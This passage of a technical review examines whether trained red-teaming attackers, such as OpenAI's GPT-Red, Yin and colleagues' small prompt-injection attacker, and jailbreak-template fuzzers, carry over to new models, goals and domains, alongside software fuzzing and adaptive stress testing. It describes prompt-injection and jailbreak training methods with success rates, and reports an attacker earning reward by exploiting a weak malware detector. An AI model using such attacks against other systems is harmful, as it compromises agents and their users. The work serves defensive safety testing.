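Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red on a far larger scale, with roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on one of its recent GPT-5 models. They started from GPT-5.5 and used self-play, in which the attacker and the defending models learn at the same time. The attacker earns a reward when an attack succeeds within the rules of the exercise, and a defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task.

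In smaller experiments, the attacker's success rate fell when the defender learned to resist an approach and recovered when the attacker found a new one. Later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones at breaking nearly every version of the defender, old or new, so the attacker had kept its earlier skills while adapting to the current defender. When only the attacker learned, it did better against the defender it trained on and worse against others.

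An attacker facing a single defender often ended up using only a few strategies. Reinforcement learning encourages this because it makes rewarded approaches more likely, leaving fewer attempts to discover alternatives. Adding a defender that resists the favoured approach removes the easy reward. With many defenders that each resist different attacks, the attacker does best by finding out what works on the one it faces.

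In the test with nine defenders, attacks found on one often failed on the others, which fits this account. This rules out a single trick that breaks all nine, but the attacker could have learned a separate trick for each familiar model. To show that it has learned to probe unfamiliar models, it has to succeed on one outside its training.

In one test of GPT-Red in unfamiliar environments, Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from the public prompt-injection competition, removed the human-written attacks, and had AI models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 with no attacker training did about as well as the human testers when it wrote attacks without querying the target. It did much better when it could try out drafts, and GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not. GPT-Red trained against OpenAI's earlier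 models up to GPT-5.5, possibly including GPT-5.1, so this test is better evidence of transfer to new scenarios than to new models.

The researchers also changed the harness, the software through which the attacker works. In the new harness, GPT-Red chose which of ten unfamiliar tasks to attack next and used what it learned on one task in others. The target was a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini. Over three runs, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 did about equally well on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. An average over all ten tasks would not have shown that the training helped on the harder ones.

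There is less evidence on unfamiliar models. Wallace and colleagues took attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them on GPT models it had not trained against, up to GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earliest GPT-5 models as on later ones. But this tested stored attacks, mostly on older models, whereas a drop-in attacker is meant to attack the next model.

GPT-Red succeeded against the next model, GPT-5.6, less than 4% of the time in the competition scenarios, even though it could query the model as it worked. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so the result mainly shows that GPT-5.6 learned to resist this particular attacker. It doesn't show how GPT-Red would do against an equally capable model that had never seen its attacks. Earlier GPT models, from GPT-5.2 onwards, had trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, which complicates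 comparisons with them too.

GPT-5.6 also resisted every human attack in the competition's dataset, once Wallace and colleagues had corrected one grading error. They then ranked GPT-Red's stored attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also tested it on entire datasets and a domain left out of training. GPT-5.6 was less secure in these tests, resisting between just over 50% and 89% of attempts.

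### Stronger targets

A new model may differ from the old one in its weaknesses, or it may simply be harder to outwit. Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, studied the second possibility. They tested more than 500 pairs of attacker and target with jailbreak methods in which a language model imitates a human tester. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. (A later version of the study's title calls these regularities "trends" instead of laws.)

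This capability gap can look like a failure to transfer, because an attacker with fixed abilities will do worse on each more capable generation even if every generation has the same weaknesses. Retention helps separate the two effects. If an attacker of the same size does equally badly after training directly on the new model, the original attacker probably failed because it was too weak, not because it trained on a different model.

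A more capable model may be no harder to attack than its predecessor if its developer neglects safety training. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al., 2025) found that larger models weren't consistently harder to attack unless they had explicit safety training. Giving the attacker more computing power steadily increased its success, even against models trained to resist attacks. Attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders did in every model studied, although defenders might gain the advantage in the long run by training larger models to resist attacks.

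Training can also make up for a large gap in capability. Panfilov and colleagues studied attackers that relied on their general abilities, whereas TRACE trained a model with only 3 billion weights to attack. It averaged more than 80% success on its three open targets. A rival method that used the much more capable GPT-4o as its attacker averaged 38.4%. Even on gpt-oss-120b, which has 40 times as many weights as the attacker, TRACE succeeded about three-quarters of the time without further training.

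Belaire and colleagues found something similar with an attacker built on Llama-3-8B. Within five turns, it succeeded on 62.5% of requests against the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B and 41.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, when both models could see the whole conversation. Of seven other methods, the best succeeded on 20.0% of requests against GPT-5.4-mini, and four never succeeded. With 30 turns, the attacker succeeded on 95.0% of requests against Llama-3.1-8B, 86.5% against its 70-billion-parameter version and 55.0% against GPT-4o.

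The capability gap could explain these declining figures, but so could stricter safety training in the larger models or habits that the attacker learned from its original target. Training an attacker of the same size directly on GPT-4o would help distinguish between these explanations.

An attacker must be willing to attack as well as able to. In two cases that *Red-TTT* examines closely, the attacker at first refused its instruction to red team. Training can overcome this, as it did for the safety-trained model in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), which also learned to pursue attack goals it had not seen in training. When an untrained attacker scores close to zero, the reason may be that it refused to attack rather than that the target is robust.

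### Reaching a strong target in stages

Yin and colleagues used a very small Qwen model, with 4 billion weights, to write prompt injections against agents doing routine tasks. The agents ran on two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra. When the researchers trained the attacker directly against either version, it never succeeded, so every reward was zero and it learned nothing. They solved this by training it against a series of increasingly robust models. The table shows the share of test cases in which at least one of ten attempts worked.

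| Training targets, in order | Success on GPT-5.6-Luna | Success on GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Final target only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | 1.4% | not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | 87.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | not reported | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | 93.8% | 45.0% |

Training on an easier target first isn't enough by itself. GPT-4o-mini is also easier to break than Luna, but the attacker that had learned to break it almost never succeeded on Luna, so it had little to learn from there. Yin and colleagues recommend testing the attacker on each new target before training on it. If the attacker ever succeeds, it can start to learn, even if its success rate is too low to be useful in itself.

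Retention is undefined here because it would require dividing by the score of the attacker trained directly on Terra, which was zero. Experience on other models made it possible to train an attacker against a target this hard.

The finished attacker then worked against six models it had not trained against. Within ten attempts, it succeeded in 95.4% of test cases on a DeepSeek model, 87.1% on a Qwen model with a defence against prompt injection, 47.3% on GPT-6-Luna, 35.5% on Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, and about 22% each on a GLM model and a Gemini model. Before training, the attacker had scored zero on five of the six and 0.2% on Muse Spark, so almost all its success came from training on other models.

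The results also depended on the task. The attacker had trained only on tasks involving GitHub, a site for sharing code. On GPT-6-Luna, it succeeded in 80.0% of GitHub cases but only 15.0% of shopping cases. The gap was much smaller on Terra, at 58.3% and 31.7%, and there was no gap on the DeepSeek model. Success on one kind of task in a new model is therefore a poor predictor of success on another.

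Yin and colleagues continued training the attacker on only one of the six models, Muse Spark 1.2. This raised its success rate from 14.2% to 61.9% for single attempts and from 35.5% to 82.3% within ten attempts. The original attacker's retention was therefore 23% for single attempts and 43% for ten. Retention is higher with ten attempts because the better attacker often succeeds early and has less to gain from the extra attempts.

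Meta then released Muse Spark 1.3, which it said was more resistant to prompt injection. The attacker trained on version 1.2 succeeded in 73.9% of test cases on version 1.3, about 90% of its earlier success rate. The attacker trained only up to Terra succeeded in 22.0%. In Mitra's study, replayed attacks kept only about 7% of their success between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. The two studies involve different kinds of failure, and the gap between the Gemma generations may be larger than the gap between the Muse Spark versions. Still, the contrast suggests that testers should keep the trained attacker, as well as its old prompts, for testing new versions.

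On average, a single attempt by the small attacker worked 18.3% of the time on GPT-5.6 Terra and 69.6% on GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with OpenAI's figure of less than 4% for GPT-Red. The two groups used different tasks, Yin and colleagues let the models reason less before answering, and OpenAI may have tested another version of GPT-5.6. Even allowing for these differences, GPT-5.6 seems to resist GPT-Red partly because it was trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

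Outsiders can't check this by running GPT-Red on other models, because OpenAI has released neither the attacker nor its full training recipe. Other attacks are often hard to rerun too. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reviewed recent attacks on agents that operate computers and found that every published success rate above 25% was for a model that is no longer accessible, relied on unreleased attack text, or both.

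RL-Hammer, one of the methods the review covered, had a reported success rate of 98% on GPT-4o. When Yin and colleagues used the method to train an attacker against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, its success rate was zero on both. This shows that the training method failed on harder targets, but not how the original attacker would have performed on them. Hand-written attacks are easier to rerun but may be a poor substitute for trained attackers. In the review's own tests, they failed in all 140 attempts on current browser agents, while optimised text succeeded up to 100% of the time on the same model in a coding benchmark. The different tasks could explain some of this gap.

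## Fuzzers on new programs and new models

Before anyone trained attackers for language models, software testers were asking whether what a fuzzer learned on one program could help it on another. Their experiments are a useful comparison because a fuzzer can run a program millions of times and measure its progress without a judge.

### The fuzzing loop

A fuzzer starts with a few valid inputs, called seeds, and repeats four steps. *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (Kitsios, Böhme and Bacchelli, 2025) describes these steps for AFL++, a widely used fuzzer for ordinary software.

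1. The fuzzer picks a seed, favouring small ones and ones it has seldom picked before.
2. It mutates the seed by applying between 2 and 16 random changes in a row. AFL++ has 32 types of change, such as flipping a bit or deleting a block of the file.
3. It runs the program on the result and records which parts of the code ran. This record is called code coverage.
4. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input as a possible bug. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds.

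Suppose a program reads times of day and the only seed is 12:30. If the fuzzer changes it to 12:31, the program runs the same code, so the fuzzer discards the new input. Changing the seed to 1x:30 triggers the program's error handling for the first time, so the fuzzer keeps that input as a new seed, even though the program hasn't crashed. A later mutation shortens the new seed to 1x: and the program crashes because it tries to include the missing minutes in its error message.

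The basic loop makes every choice by fixed rules or at random. Other fuzzers learn which seed to pick or how to mutate it, and some newer ones replace mutation with a trained model that writes the inputs. A tester can save what a fuzzer has learned and try it on another program.

### Learning which seed to pick

In *MEUZZ*, Chen, Ahmadi and colleagues (2020) trained a model to rank seeds. Their fuzzer works alongside a slower tool that analyses the conditions in a program's code to calculate which inputs would reach untried paths. When they ran an earlier system of this type for 24 hours, the slower tool processed only 23% of the waiting seeds, so the order in which it takes them matters a great deal.

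MEUZZ describes each seed by features such as its size, the number of comparisons the program makes while reading it, and the number of unexplored branches next to its path. A linear model uses these features to predict how many seeds will descend from that seed. None of the features is specific to one program or file format, so the model can rank seeds for any program.

Chen and colleagues trained a model on each of eight programs, then started the fuzzer on each program with a model trained on a different program. The baseline was the same fuzzer starting with random settings and learning as it went. Starting with a model from a different program improved coverage in 38 of the 56 combinations, and in 10 of them by more than 10%. Starting with a model from the same program improved coverage by 7.1% on average.

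Results varied a lot by program. None of the seven borrowed models helped on tcpdump, which analyses network traffic, but tcpdump's model helped on almost every other program. On readelf, it did better than readelf's own model. Chen and colleagues point out that tcpdump supplied the most training data, and that its code, unusually, relies heavily on indirect function calls and recursive loops.

However, the 56 results aren't independent, because all seven borrowed models for a program are compared with the same baseline. If the baseline runs on tcpdump went well by chance, every borrowed model would look useless there. Part of the gain on other programs may also come from a head start, since the baseline had to begin with random settings.

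### Learning which mutations to combine

Kitsios and colleagues built a fuzzer, MuoFuzz, that learns which mutations work well together. It spends its first hour applying random pairs of mutations and counts N(i, j), the number of times that mutation i followed by mutation j reached new code. For the remaining 23 hours, it chooses each mutation according to the one before it:

P(j after i) = N(i, j) / Σₖ N(i, k).

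For example, suppose mutation pairs beginning with a bit flip reached new code 40 times in the first hour, and the second mutation deleted a block in 10 of those cases. MuoFuzz will then follow a quarter of its bit flips with a block deletion.

Nine of the thirteen programs tested showed a similar pattern, in which a small change worked best when a large one followed it. Each of the other four had its own pattern. On openssl, for instance, small changes worked best throughout, perhaps because large ones break its strict input format.

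The transfer test used the table of probabilities learned on one of the nine, the font library freetype, on the other twelve programs. Compared with a table learned on the program itself, the freetype table reached less code on ten programs, the same amount on one and more on one. The shortfall was never more than 3%.

This high retention is weak evidence of transfer, because AFL++ does almost as well with fixed probabilities and no learning. MuoFuzz beat AFL++ on ten of the twelve programs when it used each program's own table. With the borrowed table, it beat AFL++ on only six and did worse on five. On libpcap, MuoFuzz reached 2,840 branches with libpcap's own table and 2,769 with the borrowed one, while AFL++ reached 2,802. The borrowed table thus retained 97.5% of the branches but reached 33 fewer than AFL++.

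The borrowed table carried some information, since it beat a table of random numbers on ten of the twelve programs. Kitsios and colleagues write that it did no better than the random table on the four programs with unusual patterns, but their coverage figures show that it did better on three of them.

Most of the coverage gaps between the borrowed table and a program's own table are smaller than the variation between runs, so the result for any one program means little. Small gaps can still matter, because new code becomes much harder to find as a run goes on. On curl, MuoFuzz finished with only 0.4% more coverage than AFL++, but it passed AFL++'s final coverage almost seven hours before AFL++ reached it.

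### Replayed inputs and a transferred network

*MTFuzz* (She, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) compares replaying old inputs on a new program with replaying them and also reusing part of a neural network. The network is trained to predict which code an input will reach, and the fuzzer uses it to find the bytes most worth changing.

The researchers fuzzed one program for an hour, then replayed the inputs on a target program that reads the same type of file. In a second test, they also transferred a layer of the network and continued fuzzing on the target. They also ran the replay test with AFL, the predecessor of AFL++. The table shows retention, which is the new coverage divided by the coverage the same fuzzer reached when it ran on the target program from the start.

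| Source and target | MTFuzz inputs | MTFuzz inputs and network layer, with further fuzzing | AFL inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| size to nm | 44% | 47% | 48% |
| readelf to nm | 17% | 28% | 19% |
| nm to size | 39% | 55% | 37% |
| readelf to size | 25% | 36% | 41% |
| nm to readelf | 50% | 65% | 77% |
| size to readelf | 36% | 61% | 96% |
| libxml2 to xmlwf | 48% | 50% | 42% |
| xmlwf to libxml2 | 33% | 43% | 89% |

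Adding the network layer raised coverage for every pair. But the fuzzer was also running on the target in that test, and the study didn't include a run from the old inputs with a fresh network, which might have raised coverage just as much.

AFL's inputs transferred worst, probably because AFL found much less to begin with. Run directly on readelf, it reached 339 new connections between blocks of code, while MTFuzz reached 5,153. The study instead attributes the result to AFL's inputs being very specific to the source program, but they kept more of their value than MTFuzz's for six of the eight pairs. A tester who wanted coverage would still do better with MTFuzz's inputs, despite their lower retention.

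These percentages are far below MuoFuzz's 97%, but MTFuzz counted only new coverage, while MuoFuzz counted all the code reached in 24 hours, much of which any fuzzer would reach.

Researchers also dispute how well this family of fuzzers works on new programs. Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023), in *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*, tested several of these fuzzers on 23 programs and found that standard fuzzers almost always did better. They left out MTFuzz because it requires compiling each program in five ways. The creators of NEUZZ, the fuzzer that MTFuzz extends, replied in *When Revisiting is Wrong! Rebuttal* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2024) that bugs in the new test had left their tool running in a slow mode and made it crash early. With the bugs fixed, NEUZZ beat AFL on all four programs they tried. They didn't compare it with the newer AFL++, so they haven't answered the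 claim that standard fuzzers have overtaken it.

According to the reply, the training data was also a problem. NEUZZ is meant to learn from variations on a single seed, but the new test gave it variations on several. A learned fuzzer can therefore do badly on a new program because someone misconfigured it, though a tool this easy to misconfigure is also harder to reuse.

### A question generator for vision-language models

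In *FuzzingRL*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2026) applied fuzzing to models that answer questions about pictures. They looked for ordinary mistakes, such as miscounting cars, by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write questions that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model would get wrong.

The generator receives a photograph, one of 24 skills to test (such as colour or counting) and one of eight ways to make the question harder. One way is to add a negation, and another is to ask how many cars there would be if 20 more arrived. The generator writes several questions about the same photograph and skill, and the target answers them. A judge marks each answer right or wrong, or marks the question unanswerable. Training then makes the generator more likely to write questions like the one that caused a mistake and less likely to write questions like the lowest-scoring one.

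After four rounds, the target's error rate had risen from 13.4% to 34.5%. Xu, Mao and colleagues then gave a new set of the generator's questions to five other models. The generator wrote these questions without access to their answers, so it couldn't adapt to the five models as the trained attackers in the previous section could to their targets. People answered all the new questions correctly, while GPT-4o got 16.1% wrong, Gemini 1.5 Flash 21.3%, a newer Qwen model 26.2%, a Llama model 30.4% and a LLaVA model 32.6%.

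They report that these error rates were higher than with questions from untrained generators, but they don't give the comparison figures for each model. A rough comparison is possible for GPT-4o, which got 16.1% of the trained generator's questions wrong. It got 14.7% wrong when the questions came from a Qwen model with 72 billion weights, which was given examples of the same eight question styles but no training. However, another table in the study puts GPT-4o's error rate on the trained generator's questions at 34.5%. That is exactly the training target's error rate, so it may be a mistake. The trained generator beat the larger untrained one by either 1.4 or about 20 percentage points, depending on which figure is right.

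Training did at least make the small generator usable. Before training, every question it wrote was unanswerable.

The study also tracked transfer during training. The target's error rate rose with every round, but the error rates of three models not used in training peaked around the fourth round and sometimes fell afterwards. Xu, Mao and colleagues attribute this to the generator specialising in its target. The early rounds may have taught it about difficulties that many models share. The failures that appeared on several models included miscounting more than five objects and answering "yes" too readily. Later rounds could have added quirks of the target, the 32-billion-weight Qwen model.

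Xu, Mao and colleagues stopped at the fourth round because of the results on the other models, even though results on the training target were still improving. This is a sensible way to choose a generator for reuse, but it means the results on those other models slightly overestimate transfer. A fair estimate would require testing on models that played no part in the choice.

### Jailbreak templates on new questions and new models

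Fuzzers for language models usually mutate jailbreak templates. *TURBOFUZZLLM* (Goel, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that builds on an earlier fuzzer, GPTFuzzer. The new fuzzer picks a template from a collection, changes it with a language model or a fixed edit, and tries the result on a set of requests. If a judge finds that the changed template worked on at least one request, the fuzzer adds it to the collection.

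Templates worked very well on new requests. Goel and colleagues collected templates by fuzzing on 200 requests, then tried them on 100 new requests to the same model without further fuzzing. Across six models, between 95% and 100% of the new requests succeeded with at least one template. Each request had many chances to succeed by this measure. The collection for GPT-4o, for example, held 38 templates. The best single template for each model succeeded on 69% to 91% of the requests.

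These figures don't show whether the templates would work on a new model. The replay studies described earlier are better evidence. In those studies, the forty fuzzed conversations transferred well to several models, but the Gemma attacks mostly failed on other generations.

Rerunning the whole procedure on a new model doesn't always work either. With 4,000 queries per model, GPTFuzzer succeeded on all 200 requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 28% of those to GPT-4o. TurboFuzzLLM raised the figure for GPT-4o to 98%.

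Much of that improvement came from a fixed rule that abandons a template once it has failed on a tenth of the requests. Without this rule, success on GPT-4o fell to 31%. TurboFuzzLLM also learns which templates and mutations to choose, and success fell to 76% without the new selection methods. A tester can apply the fixed rule to any model straight away. The learned choices might be worth reusing on other models too, but Goel and colleagues didn't try them on a second model.

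### Crashes, coverage and judges

A fuzzer for ordinary software can detect a crash automatically, although a person may still have to check whether it matters. The fuzzer can also measure coverage automatically, and Nicolae and colleagues note that this kind of feedback is usually fast and takes little compute. Coverage means much the same thing in every program, so a model that learned to predict it on one program is at least predicting the right quantity on the next.

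But a fuzzer that reaches more code doesn't necessarily find more bugs. MuoFuzz reached more code than AFL++ on most programs, yet the average number of bugs the two found did not differ significantly. In MEUZZ, the least useful feature for predicting a seed's value was whether it had been the first to reach new code. The transfer tests of MEUZZ, MuoFuzz and MTFuzz all measured coverage, so they don't show whether the transferred knowledge helped find more bugs.

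Code coverage is of little use for testing a neural network, because the network runs much the same code on every input. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys fuzzers that measure coverage of the model itself, for example by counting which processing units an input activates. This method requires white-box access. It may also transfer as badly as attacks on representations do, since an input that increases coverage in one network may not increase it in another.

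Language-model fuzzers therefore usually rely on a judge, whose errors can bias the choices they learn to make. They also lack the credit for partial progress that coverage provides. TurboFuzzLLM discards any template that doesn't work on at least one request, which is like discarding the input 1x:30 because it didn't crash the program. On a model that almost never fails, such a fuzzer has nothing to build on. A judge that scores how close an answer came to a failure would help if its scores were reliable.

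Knowledge from another model should help more when a fuzzer has few queries. MuoFuzz can relearn its table in an hour, so a tester gains little by borrowing one. A language-model fuzzer with a few thousand queries can't do much trial and error, and templates that worked on an easier model may give it its first successes.

Some failures of AI models can be detected without a judge. One of FuzzingRL's methods flips a picture and asks the same question again. If the model's count of cars changes, at least one answer must be wrong, and this holds for any model. The check misses the mistake if the model gives the same wrong number twice. Xu, Mao and colleagues still needed GPT-4o and human judges to mark the answers. GPT-4o's verdicts matched human labels 88% of the time when it was confident and consistent, and 61% of the time when it wasn't.

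## New kinds of failure and other kinds of system

If a tester has trained an attacker to get insults out of a chatbot, getting the chatbot to write malware would be a new goal, because only the kind of failure changes. Testing a ship's collision-avoidance system would be a new domain, because the attacker would have to steer other ships instead of writing text, and a failure would be a collision. GPT-Red's tests in unfamiliar environments changed neither the goal nor the domain, since it was still looking for prompt injections in language-model agents.

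For a new goal, the tester needs a description of the failure and a way to recognise it. For a new domain, the tester must also specify what the attacker can observe and do, and usually how realistic its actions must be.

### Goals stated in words

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* tests how well an attacker can pursue a goal it knows only from a description. The NVIDIA researchers took their goals from garak, an open-source tool for testing language models. Garak includes detectors, which are programs that each check a reply for one kind of failure. The researchers trained their attacker without detectors because testers often don't have one for a new goal.

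They gave a Qwen model with 235 billion weights a short description of each goal, such as getting the target to produce profanity. The model wrote specific examples of the goal, ways to disguise a request for it, and five yes-or-no questions for a judge, where "yes" means the target failed. For the museum chatbots, an example might be the cost of a family ticket in dollars, a disguise might be a currency exercise, and one question might be whether the reply contains a dollar price.

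The attacker, a Qwen model with 8 billion weights, received the goal with one example and one disguise, and wrote a prompt. The target answered, and a judge model used the five questions to decide whether the attack had worked. In the best set-up, the attacker's reward was 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and −0.2 for output in the wrong format.

The fifteen training goals were mostly kinds of offensive text, such as insults, threats and slurs. The held-out goals mostly concerned code, including malware, control codes that can interfere with a user's terminal, and programs in Python, Ruby and Rust that import nonexistent packages. The researchers deliberately chose goals that training data for safety filters rarely covers, so this was a demanding test.

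Training raised average success by 51 percentage points on the training goals (from 33.89% to 85%), but by only 8.5 points on the held-out goals (from 20.87% to 29.35%). The two gains aren't strictly comparable because they were scored differently. A larger judge model scored the training goals using the same questions that had supplied the reward, which favours an attacker that has learned to exploit those questions. Garak's detectors scored the held-out goals, so some of the difference between the gains could come from the change of judge.

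The researchers chose this attacker, which had trained against a Gemma model, for its success on the training goals. Another version, trained against the 8-billion-weight Qwen model, reached 37.8% on the held-out goals, a gain twice as large. Success on the training goals was therefore a poor guide to which attacker would do best on new ones.

Success on the training goals was also a poor guide to when training should stop. Three passes through the training prompts gave the best results on those goals, but success on some held-out goals peaked earlier. The researchers suspect that after the first pass the attacker was overfitting, learning habits that suit the training goals and little else. The question generator in *FuzzingRL* showed a similar pattern with unfamiliar models. Rewarding the attacker for variety raised success on held-out goals in one set-up, but made training collapse in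 another.

On some held-out goals, both the trained and the untrained attacker scored zero because the goal in the prompts differed from the goal in the description. For one goal, the detector checked for an image link that would leak personal data, but the prompts didn't make clear that the reply had to contain an image. The attacker wrote related attacks that the detector didn't flag. These zeros don't measure how robust the targets were, since the attacker wasn't trying to cause the failure the detector checked for.

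Detectors can also misjudge replies even when the description is right. Garak's malware detector checks only whether a reply contains code. It missed PowerShell code and often missed Python code, and it flagged replies that refused the exact request but supplied something related. In an earlier experiment that used this detector as the reward, the attacker learned to earn the reward by asking vaguely for a security script. The researchers saw much less of this with the five questions.

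### What a new domain requires

Adaptive stress testing is a method for finding the most likely way for a system to fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes its use on ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid each other, while the US aviation regulator was still developing it. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, set out what a tester has to supply. The main item is a simulator that the attacker can reset and advance one step at a time. The tester also defines a set E of states that count as failures, the disturbances the attacker may cause, a way to calculate how likely each disturbance is, and a time limit. The attacker then tries to

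maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t) subject to s_t ∈ E,

where s is the state of the simulation at each step, a is the disturbance, and P is the probability of the whole sequence.

At each step, the attacker's reward is the logarithm of the probability of its disturbance, and it receives a large penalty if time runs out before a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the attacker maximizes its total reward by finding the most likely failure. Suppose a pedestrian keeps a steady pace with probability 0.96 at each step, and makes any particular sudden movement with probability 0.01. A crash that requires one sudden movement in three steps has a probability of 0.01 × 0.96 × 0.96, or about 0.9%. A crash that requires two has a probability of about 0.01%, so it earns the attacker a lower total reward.

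The tester can also reward the attacker for bringing the pedestrian close to the car. Language-model fuzzers usually lack this kind of reward for partial progress.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method from aircraft to cars, and *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models. The table shows how much each paper had to redefine.

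| System | What the attacker controls | What makes an action likely | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | The random numbers behind the simulated sensors, aircraft and pilots | The simulator's own probabilities | Two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally |
| Car at a crosswalk | The pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors | How close they are to average | The car hits the pedestrian |
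| Language model | Text added to a conversation | How likely the target would be to write that text itself | A safety filter rates the resulting text unsafe |

Hardy and colleagues applied a method for finding failures in aircraft and cars to language models. Only the method transferred, because they had to train new attackers to write text. These attackers added to harmless Reddit conversations and led four language models to produce unsafe text between 22% and 75.8% of the time.

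A definition of failure that fits several domains reduces the work of applying a method to a new one. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystanders that take no part in a task to disrupt the agents that do. They rewarded the bystanders for damaging those agents and delaying their task, which are measures that apply to both a war game and traffic. Bystanders trained separately in each setting cut the agents' win rate by 87% to 96% on four maps of the game StarCraft II, and by 80% and 40% in two driving scenarios.

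### New versions of the same system

Within one domain, an attacker trained on an old version of a system may help find failures in the next version. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, tested this on a simulated car with a blind spot and on an agent that moves around a grid. In one set of tests, the system improved with each version, so that the car's blind spot, for example, shrank from 30 degrees to 6 over ten versions. In the other set, the systems were about equally good but failed in different ways. For example, the cars had blind spots in different directions.

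Each trained attacker is a function Q that estimates, for a given situation s, the total reward that each possible disturbance would bring. Corso and Kochenderfer combined the old attackers with a new one:

Q(s) = w₀(s)Q_new(s) + w₁(s)Q₁(s) + … + w_k(s)Q_k(s).

The weights w add up to 1, and the method learns them along with Q_new. If a new car still has part of the old blind spot, the method can give more weight to an old attacker when the pedestrian is in that part, and to the new attacker everywhere else. If the old attackers are useless, the method can shift the weight to the new one.

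With the improving car, this method sometimes needed less than a tenth of the training steps that a fresh attacker needed to reach nearly its best performance. With the improving grid agent, it saved up to 50% of the steps. But when the grid agents failed in different ways, it needed more steps than a fresh attacker. Corso and Kochenderfer solved this by letting the method learn to transform the situation before passing it to an old attacker, and to transform the old attacker's estimates afterwards. For example, a transformation could reflect the grid so that an attack from the left becomes one from above. With learned transformations, the method again saved up to 50% of the steps.

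The simplest form of reuse was often worse than none. Corso and Kochenderfer took the latest attacker and retrained only the last layer of its network. It started well ahead of one trained from scratch but ended up behind in three of the four sets of tests.

These savings leave out the effort of training the old attackers. That is fair if the tester had to test the earlier versions anyway, but not if the tester trains attackers on old versions just to prepare for a new one.

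More recent work on ships supports the same conclusion. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained an attacker that steers several ships towards a vessel with a collision-avoidance system. They report that the attacker worked in different kinds of encounter, improved with continued training, and "can be made effective" against another version of the system. This last claim is weaker than saying that the attacker worked on the other version without changes.

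### From a cheap simulator to a detailed one

A detailed simulator may be too slow for the thousands of runs an attacker needs in order to learn. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) therefore looked for a crash in a faster, less detailed simulator first, then used that crash to guide the search in a detailed one. The scenario was a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk.

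They took the disturbances that caused a crash in the simpler simulator and replayed them in the detailed one. Whether or not this caused a crash, they then trained the attacker from a point ten steps before the end of that run, where it had few decisions left to make. Each time it found a crash, they moved the starting point four steps earlier, until it could cause a crash from the beginning. The attacker could depart from the original disturbances, so the crash it found could differ from the original. If it found no crash from five starting points in a row, they dismissed the original crash as a product of the simpler simulator's inaccuracy.

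The table shows the number of steps in the detailed simulator before the first crash. In the second-to-last column, the attacker also started with the weights it had learned in the less detailed simulator.

| What the detailed simulator adds | Direct search | Guided by the cheap crash | Guided, with the old weights | Steps in the cheap simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter time steps | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 25,600 |
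| More precise numbers | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 57,200 |
| A filter for noisy tracking | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 112,000 |
| Simulated laser sensors | 135,000 | 6,330 | Not possible | 100,000 |

The guided search saved between 56% and 95% of the detailed steps, but whether that is worthwhile depends on how much compute the simpler steps take. In the third case, the search used 112,000 simpler steps to save 26,200 detailed ones, which reduces total compute only if a simpler step takes less than about 23% of the compute of a detailed one. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer give one figure per case, so it is also unclear how much the savings would vary between runs.

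The method also worked on DriveSim, a detailed simulator that NVIDIA built for the car industry. It found a crash there in 4,060 steps, which took ten hours, after 265,450 steps in the faster simulator. There was no direct search in DriveSim for comparison.

Reusing the old weights was faster in all three cases where the table has a figure. In other cases, an attacker with the old weights found no crash, although one with fresh weights did. The old attacker had probably settled on a narrow range of actions and no longer explored enough. With the laser sensors, the attacker had different actions to choose from, so the old weights didn't fit the new network. The crash that took little compute to find could still serve as a guide.

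A search that starts from crashes found in a simpler simulator may miss failures that occur only in the detailed one. Missing them matters little to a tester who wants one realistic crash to study, but it could badly distort an estimate of how often the car crashes.

Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, switch between simulators throughout the search instead. Their program picks the test expected to give the most information for the computation it requires. They assume that the safety margin in a more detailed simulator is a constant multiple of the margin in the next less detailed one, plus a learned correction. They found failures with less computation than methods that used only the most detailed simulator. The savings would probably shrink if margins in the less detailed simulators were poor predictors of those in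 the more detailed ones.

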